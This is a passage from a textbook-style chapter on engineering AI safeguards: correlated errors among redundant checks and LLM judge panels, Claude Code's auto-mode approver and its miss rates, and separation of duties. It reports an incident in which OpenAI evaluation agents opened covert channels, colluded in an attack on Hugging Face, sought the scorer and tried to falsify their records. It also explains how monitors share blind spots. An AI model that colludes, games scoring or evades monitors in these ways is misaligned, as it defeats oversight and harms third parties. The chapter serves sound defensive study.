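Unlike the wires in a bridge cable, which can break one at a time, identical copies of a program all fail on the same inputs. The textbook chapter *Safety* therefore recommends redundancy only against random errors, mainly those of hardware.

An obvious remedy is to write the program several times. In N-version programming, separate teams work from the same specification, all versions run on the same input, and the system takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using two-version designs in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. The case for the method rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

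*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

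Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 inputs with more than one failure. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption of independence.

In their counts, a program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, while two programs failed together on about 13, averaged over all possible pairs. Adding a second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 54. This is a large gain, but the factor would have been about 1,900 if the programs had failed independently.

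The shared faults were errors of reasoning. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue at the limited precision the task used. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. These faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson note that they tested a single small application. They conclude that a calculation of the reliability of N-version programming must allow for shared errors, not that the method is useless.

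### Some cases are hard for everyone

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would fail on input x. If two of them work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

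P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, so separately written programs fail independently only in that case.

Consider a check on requests to a model. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are easy, so that only 2.5% of the checks a designer might build would miss them. The other 20% are hard, and 40% of checks would miss them. The average miss rate is 10%. Two separately built checks both miss

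0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² ≈ 3.3%

which is more than three times the 1% that independence predicts. An attacker who learns which requests are hard will send only those. Each check then misses 40% and the pair misses 16%, although neither check has changed.

A majority vote can make errors more likely on hard cases. If 60% of checks would wrongly approve a request, a panel of three approves it 65% of the time, and a panel of nine 73% of the time. If any one of the nine could stop the request, it would get through only about 1% of the time.

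Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population of programmers. If they come from two populations that find different inputs hard, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two difficulties. This covariance can be zero, or negative when one check is strong where the other is weak. But the populations have to differ in ways that affect which inputs they find hard. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

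### Panels of language models

For a long time, the main objection to N-version programming was its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again, now that language models write code cheaply. Checking has also become cheap. A designer can ask several language models to grade or approve another model's output and then take a vote. Researchers call models in this role judges. Designers hope that judges from different companies make different mistakes.

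Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors, using more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Two models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when developer and architecture were held constant.

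These figures describe which wrong answers two models give when both are wrong. A safety check that can only label a case "harmful" or "harmless" has just one possible wrong answer, so two checks that are both wrong will always agree. The relevant measure for a safeguard is therefore how often both checks are wrong on the same case.

#### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine judges from seven model families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and took the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

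A standard formula from survey statistics turns that correlation into an effective number of judges, meaning how many independent judges would give as much information as the panel. The variance of an average of k independent errors is 1/k times the variance of one error. If the errors have an average correlation φ, it is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times as large instead. Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for n gives the effective number:

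n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which here is about 2.6. Even a thousand more judges with the same average correlation would therefore be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Five judges are equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, so the last four together added the equivalent of less than one.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli calculated that it would have been right on about 94% if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

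Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the answers and adding randomness to the judges' outputs barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap, and the best stable method on any dataset closed about 11%.

Eckhardt and Lee's account suggests that difficulty should explain much of the shortfall, but Kohli found that it explained only 6.8%, or 13.5% with a finer measure. The two are compatible because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, while θ depends on how many of the judges available to a designer would fail on it. An item can be clear to people and still mislead most models trained on similar text.

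#### Frontier judges share more of their errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models each used with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

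Three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula for two checks, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of cases would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases at that correlation, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

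The effective number measures how much information the judges duplicate, not how good each judge is, so a panel with a high number can still be inaccurate. Hossain and colleagues compared the panels directly on 400 response pairs. The ten small judges were worth 3.75 independent ones, and their majority was right 60% of the time, counting ties as errors. The three frontier judges were worth only 1.41, but their majority was right 93% of the time.

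#### How far the evidence reaches

None of these experiments tested a safeguard at work. The judges were grading text, nobody was trying to deceive them, and some of the labels were debatable. If the human majority chose a doubtful label and all nine judges rejected it, Kohli's method counts nine shared errors, which raises φ. But doubtful labels are unlikely to explain the whole result. On items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges, and on a set of paired responses with fixed answers, it was worth 1.99. The closest test to safety work used PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset that Hossain and colleagues included. On that dataset, the three frontier judges had an error correlation of 0.60 and an average accuracy of only 71%. This is a reason for concern about panels of safety monitors, though the correlation for any particular pair of monitors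 still has to be measured.

Defenders of panels reply that a panel does better than its average member. Kohli accepts this and cites earlier work by Verga and colleagues, in which panels of small, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets. Kohli's own data also support the claim: the average judge was right on about 67.5% of items and the panel on 72.0%. But the best single judge reached 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A designer needs cases with known answers to find the best judge. Without them, a panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a poor one.

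### Choosing a check that fails differently

A designer who wants a second check with different weaknesses has several options.

#### Another developer's model

This is the easiest option to set up. It requires a second model call for every case, adds some delay, and discloses users' data to another company. It also avoids having a judge assess a closely related model, since judges tend to favour models that resemble them. But it may do little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from one family and 0.39 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with correlations of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Google's own judges.

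A weaker model may add more independent evidence. In the same experiment, the errors of a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07. Suppose those errors were missed harms. If the frontier judge missed 8% of harms and the small one missed 34%, about 3.6% would get past both, compared with about 4.8% for two frontier judges. But if the small judge also blocked a third of harmless cases, few users would tolerate the system.

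Changing the type of model does not guarantee different mistakes either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with two classifier-like models that return only probabilities. In the cases where each classifier was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated the first classifier's wrong answer 96.0% of the time and the second's 86.5%. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. The classifiers therefore added little as a second opinion, though they may still be worth using because they were far cheaper to run.

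#### Another kind of evidence

Two checks that read the same text can be misled by the same sentence. A check that uses different evidence avoids that shared cause of failure. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that carries radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) as well as cameras. Darkness can blind a camera without affecting the radar.

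For an AI agent, the equivalent is to check what happened as well as the agent's account of it. If a coding agent reports that it has fixed a fault, the second check can run the tests. If an assistant reports that it has paid an invoice, the check can compare the bank's record with the original order. A false email from an attacker may deceive the assistant, but it does not change the bank's record.

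The designer has to connect the second source of evidence and decide what happens when the two sources disagree. For some questions, such as whether a piece of advice was wise, no second source exists. Different sources can also fail together, for example when the agent being checked wrote the tests.

#### A simple checker over a complex model

A designer can also put a small, predictable program in charge of a complicated model. In the doer/checker design, the doer carries out the task by whatever means work best, and the checker blocks any output that breaks a safety rule. In a related design, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine while a small module monitors the machine's state. If the machine nears a state from which a simple backup controller could not recover it, the module hands control to the backup. Engineers then need to apply the most demanding verification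 only to the checker, or to the backup controller and the module that switches to it.

*Safety* uses the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast because it has failed to recognise a pedestrian. A checker for that robot doesn't need to recognise anyone. It can read the distance d to the nearest object from a range sensor and apply the brakes whenever

d < v² / (2a) + margin

where v is the robot's speed and a is how hard it can brake. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. An engineer can work out from the rule alone when it will fail.

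Such designs are attractive because machine learning falls far short of the reliability that critical systems may need. The National Academies note that a 5% error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while critical subsystems may have to keep their failure rate below one in a billion. Reaching that level would take seven checks that each fail 5% of the time, even if their failures were independent, and the evidence above gives little reason to expect seven independent models. The National Academies conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap. They cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, for the point that learned components need a more specialised safety process than conventional ones.

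A simple checker takes engineering time to write, and it will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. The robot will brake for a plastic bag because the rule cannot distinguish a bag from a child. The system also needs a safe action to take once the checker has intervened. The checker and the model can fail together if both depend on the same sensor.

For a language model, the main problem is that many harms have no simple test. Code can check that a payment is under £600, that a message goes to an approved address or that a program passes its tests, but it can't judge whether a summary leaves out the one fact that matters, whether a reply manipulates a lonely user, or whether a chemistry question comes from a student or someone planning to poison people. Sometimes the designer can change the task so that code can check more of it. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a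 small program can verify every step, however long the proof is, though a person still has to confirm that it proves the theorem they wanted.

#### A model that predicts but does not act

When no simple rule can describe a harm, the check has to be a model. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this model be non-agentic, meaning that it answers questions about the world and pursues no goals in it. Their design, Scientist AI, would learn to explain observations by weighing competing theories, and would report its uncertainty. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate passed a set threshold.

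The proposal addresses the danger that two goal-directed models might cooperate against the people they work for, which the judge experiments did not examine. A predictor without goals would have no reason to join in. But it could share the agent's blind spots if it learned from the same text, so a designer should measure its independence from the agent. Training the predictor would also be a large project, every action would require another model call, and people would have to define harm and choose the threshold.

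### Measuring whether two checks fail together

A developer may claim that two checks are independent because different teams built them or different companies supplied them. The experiments above show that neither fact is enough. An assessor can test the claim as follows:

1. Collect cases that people have labelled as harmful, including attacks written specifically against this system. Labels from a model related to the checks would hide the errors they share. Kohli avoided a newer benchmark for this reason, because language models had supplied some of its labels.
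2. Run every check on every case. In normal operation the second check may see only what the first let through, so ordinary logs may not show how it does on the rest.
3. Count the cases that all the checks miss, and compare the count with what the separate miss rates would give if they were independent.
4. Repeat the count for each type of harm and attack. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions get worse.
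5. Run the checks on harmless cases too, to find out how many the combination stops.

Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful cases, the first check misses 100, the second misses 100, and both miss 45. If the checks failed independently, we would expect both to miss 10. Rearranging the formula gives φ = (0.045 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.39. The assessor should report the 45 joint misses first, because those are the harmful cases that get through.

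A small sample can't show that joint misses are very rare. If an assessor finds no joint misses in 300 representative cases, they can rule out a joint miss rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a joint miss.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains how disagreement between judges can reveal errors without labelled answers. If two judges give different verdicts on the same question, at least one of them is wrong. With enough disagreement, the counts alone can prove that at least one judge falls below a required accuracy, although they don't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges are accurate, because they may share the same mistake. Disagreement between checks is therefore a useful alarm once the system is running, but a long period of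 agreement is not evidence that the system is safe.

At the failure rates that aviation requires, even labelled tests are not enough to show that two checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in that range, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence. If a developer claims this independence for two learned models, an assessor should ask them to name a part of the system that would prevent the harm even if both models missed it.

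## Dividing the work so that no one can misuse the whole: separation of duties

A second check does little good if the person doing the work also controls the check, because they can commit a fraud and then approve it. Separation of duties divides a dangerous task among several parties so that none of them can complete it alone.

### A rule from accounting

In a company that separates duties, one clerk orders goods, a second records their arrival and a third authorises the payment. If the first clerk orders from a fake supplier, the fraud succeeds only if a colleague records a delivery that never came. Armed forces apply a stricter version, the two-person rule, to nuclear weapons. Two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both.

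Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, turned the accountants' practice into a model for computer systems. Military security concentrated on keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. In their model, users can't edit important data directly. They can only run approved programs that keep the data consistent, in the way that double-entry bookkeeping records each payment in two accounts that must balance. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of the form

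(user, program, data)

and refuses everything else. Someone must certify that the list keeps conflicting duties apart. Anyone who certifies a program must have no right to run it. Otherwise a programmer could write a payment program with a convenient flaw, approve it and use it.

Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation of duties fails if employees collude, and that auditors assume they won't when certifying a company's controls. They thought this less risky than it sounds, because the method has a good record against fraud. They also suggested choosing the people for an operation at random, so that nobody planning a fraud can count on a willing partner.

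Collusion is difficult for people for three reasons. Their interests differ, so the warehouse worker gains nothing from the purchasing clerk's fraud unless the clerk shares the money. One of them has to propose the scheme to the other, who may report it. If they are caught, they can lose their jobs or go to prison.

### Two copies in two roles

Suppose a company tells one instance of a model to buy supplies and another instance of the same model to approve payments and reject anything suspicious. Each of the three conditions holds less well here than it would for two human clerks.

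The instances have different instructions, which usually lead to different behaviour. But copies of a model share its flaws, so if training rewarded finishing a task over obeying a rule, the approver has the same tendency as the buyer. Neither has a salary or a reputation of its own that would give it a reason to oppose the other.

Two copies of the same model that receive similar information can reach the same bad conclusion without conspiring, so there may be no message for a monitor to intercept. Choosing the approver at random doesn't help if every candidate is another copy.

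Punishment has no clear equivalent for AI models. The company can shut an instance down, but most instances stop anyway when their task ends. It can also penalise the behaviour in later training, but that changes the model's tendencies in every role at once and works only on misconduct that somebody noticed.

Dividing the work still has some value. Ordinary code can give the payment key only to the approver and keep the supplier's emails away from the approver, so an instruction hidden in an email would reach only the buyer. This applies least privilege to each instance, which helps against accidents and prompt injection but does much less against a fault that both instances acquired in training.

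### Many narrow models or one general one

Hendrycks suggests separating duties by building many narrow models instead of one general model. Drexler (2019) had developed a similar idea, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that a collection of AI services, each with a bounded job, could reach superhuman ability across a very wide range of tasks without any single agent pursuing long-term goals of its own. One service might propose a design while another looks for its flaws. Drexler thought designers could prevent collusion by using systems with different knowledge and objectives, giving them opposed roles, and limiting their memory and communication.

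Narrow models would separate duties well. A translation model that knows nothing about banking can't empty an account, even if someone gives it the password. Misusing the whole system would require several models with different abilities to fail together.

Today, developers mostly train one general-purpose model instead and prompt copies of it to act as a planner, several workers and a reviewer. This costs less than training a model for each job, and each improvement to the model benefits every role. Narrow models also perform poorly on requests that extend beyond their specialty, which are the requests people most want an assistant to handle.

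A diagram with separate boxes for planner, worker and reviewer may represent only one party. An assessor should ask which model performs each role, which credentials it holds and which text it reads. If the answers are the same for two roles, dividing the work between them hasn't separated any duties.

### Reviewers that favour similar models

Using a different model as the reviewer may not prevent leniency. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them.

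They first needed a measure of resemblance that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), works on multiple-choice questions:

1. Take the probability that each model gives to each option, and work out how likely the two are to choose the same one. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
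2. Work out the agreement expected from two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real ones, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options.
3. Divide the excess over the expected agreement by the largest excess possible:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Suppose two models each assign the right answer an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing, so a high value means they tend to make the same mistakes.

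Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark the work of 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions from 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

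Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

Part of that correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and remained statistically significant for all of them. It was generally weaker for the larger judges. A company therefore can't remove the bias just by barring a model from reviewing its own work.

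More worryingly, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind companies use as reviewers. The study covered only open models from 2025 or earlier, but its finding agrees with the work in the previous section, where more accurate models also shared more errors and a panel of nine judges was only about as useful as two independent ones.

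The study covered only questions with definite answers, and it found a correlation between similarity and leniency but did not prove that similarity causes leniency. Proving this would require a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

Other work suggests how the leniency arises. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models could often identify their own text and tended to score it higher than other text. When further training made a model better at recognising its own text, its preference for that text grew. Kim and colleagues studied a simpler mechanism that doesn't require recognition. A judge that uses its own answers as the key accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. In their tests, judges overrated models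 weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

A reviewer with a trustworthy answer key would avoid much of this problem, but reviewers of an agent's actions seldom have one. The designer therefore has to control what the reviewer reads.

### A model that approves another's actions

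Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most requests were probably harmless, so neither figure shows how many requests people approved without reading them.

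In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than engineers with a stake in the code. But real users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them and only 3% of its permission requests, which also suggests that people give less attention to small, frequent questions.

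#### What the approver sees

In auto mode, a model takes over the user's job of approving actions:

1. Ordinary rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
2. The approver, which at launch was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, examines everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
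3. If it blocks the action, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
4. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

The approver sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad command. It also removes the agent's tool results, so an instruction planted in a web page doesn't reach the approver directly. When Anthropic put this material back, the approver did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

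Because of this restriction, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. When the main agent hands work to a subagent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so the user appears to have authorized every delegated task. The approver therefore also checks each task when the main agent delegates it.

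#### How often it errs

Anthropic tested the approver on 10,000 ordinary actions from its staff's sessions, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Excessive actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

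The second stage can only release what the first has blocked, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The agent had made the same mistake when it proposed the command, so the two models may share a weakness that hiding the agent's explanations can't remove.

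Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. In the experiment with paid testers, it had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so using both checks would have blocked few more than auto mode alone. Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm.

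Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the approver with artificial attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the approver more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Results depend heavily on the test cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 128 deliberately varied requests, in which auto mode let through 81% of the actions that the testers considered risky. The figure needs caution because BestHub's account is second-hand and a Claude model did the first round of labelling. Even so, companies have good reason to test an approver on their own work before relying on the published rates.

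Auto mode is a sensible replacement for a person who has stopped reading the requests they approve. The approver receives different information than the agent does, but both are models from the same developer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows about copies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safeguards of its public products switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR,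 a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave METR access to about 1,300 of the agents' records. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Giving the agents separate tasks did not give them opposed interests. Each agent would be scored only on its own task, yet the agents shared discoveries freely, and some risked failing so that others could learn something. METR used a model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Almost all mentioned learning how the test was scored or gaining access to the scorer, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

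The agents also cooperated easily. Agents new to the channel often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Of 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

The threat of a penalty backfired. Many agents assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated, although no such check was running. Some looked for ways to falsify their records. Others reasoned that they were already disqualified and had little to lose, so they volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. An employee who already expects to be fired is hard to deter for much the same reason.

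A few agents did not fully cooperate. One identified the activity as malicious and refused to take part, while another avoided some destructive actions but continued with the rest. Under separation of duties, one refusal at a necessary step should stop the operation. Here no step depended on any particular agent's consent, so the others could continue.

The incident doesn't show whether a copy with the power of veto would have used it, because OpenAI had not assigned any of these agents to check another. There was also no comparison group of unrelated models. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement shows that cooperation can extend beyond copies of a single model, but both models came from OpenAI. Training may also explain some of the behaviour, so copies trained differently might cooperate less. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and OpenAI wrote in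 its technical report that the research model's training overlapped with a period when agents were already leaving each other unauthorised messages.

A designer should treat copies as potential partners and enforce their separation with code. Clark and Wilson's list works only if the system can tell users apart, but OpenAI's agents at first shared one credential for the internal service. OpenAI removed that credential from new work about two weeks before 20 July, when it first traced the attack to its agents. Within days of that change, agents found another way to leave messages. Separate identities are therefore necessary but not enough. The designer also has to remove any place where one agent can write and another can read, unless the work requires it. A dangerous step should need a key that only a person or a very different system holds.

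The investigation itself had a self-review problem. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining. One of its analyses did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the action. METR noticed no lies, but it wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

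### Separation among people and organisations

People still have different interests, take a risk when they propose a crime, and can go to prison. Separation of duties therefore works best among the people and organisations around a model.

#### Access to the model's parameters

Someone who copies a model's parameters, or weights, can run it without any of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation for access to the weights among the company's security measures. Under such a rule, one employee requests access, another approves it, and the system refuses any request without the second person's approval. The administrators who maintain the system must not be able to grant themselves access, for the same reason that Clark and Wilson's certifier must not run the program they certify.

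The rule slows researchers down and requires an approver to be available. It can also become a formality. The experiment with Claude Code's testers suggests that somebody who approves fifty routine requests may not read the next one. A company can reduce this risk by arranging its work so that few tasks require direct access to the weights.

#### A legal requirement for two people

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to separate duties among people when they use AI for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

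EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the main uses, where it would be disproportionate. The Act's recital 73 also allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. Both people check a match that the same system selected, so a chance resemblance may mislead both. An organisation can reduce that risk by hiding the first person's verdict from the second. The duty has not taken effect yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the earliest start date for the Act's high-risk duties is now 2 December 2027.

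#### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are less dependent on a company than its own safety staff, who rely on it for pay and promotion. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

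METR's investigation shows how independent such a review can be when the company controls access. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed questions did not cover how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could state whether the removals mattered to its conclusions.

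METR writes that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Still, an evaluator that needs the company's goodwill for its next visit shares an interest with the company. An embedded evaluator will see more but may also become more dependent on the company. Contracts can help by guaranteeing access to records and a right to publish. Evaluators also need enough time. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover whether instances of a model colluded and whether training reinforced the behaviour, which METR expects could take weeks or months.

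#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On paper, this separates three duties: managers run the controls, the auditor examines them and the committee oversees both. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*.

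Financial auditing shows what such an arrangement needs. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. For listed companies, the act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a board committee of independent directors. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, because the fees gave them a reason to be lenient. Breaches can lead to fines or prison. To judge the AI accord, one would ask who appoints and pays the auditor, what the auditor may publish, and what happens to a company that ignores it.

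### When models write the safeguards

Separation of duties among people is harder to maintain when models do much of the programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Safeguards are also code, and if a model writes the program that checks its permissions and another copy of the model reviews the change, the model has in effect certified its own restrictions, which Clark and Wilson's rule forbids.

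Under auto mode's default rules, the approver should block an agent that tries to change its own permission settings or disable logging. This is useful, but a model still makes the decision. A company can also use ordinary code to protect the files that contain its permission checks, logs and approval rules. The agent may propose a change to those files, but the change takes effect only after one named person reviews it and a second releases it.

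The list of protected files has to be short, because if every change needs two signatures, reviewers will soon approve the important ones with as little attention as the rest. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more code changes, which leaves people with more to review.

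## Choosing what happens when the system fails or is unsure: fail-safes

Limits, second checks and divided duties make harm less likely, but each sometimes fails. The designer therefore has to decide what the system will do when a part breaks or the model is uncertain.

### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

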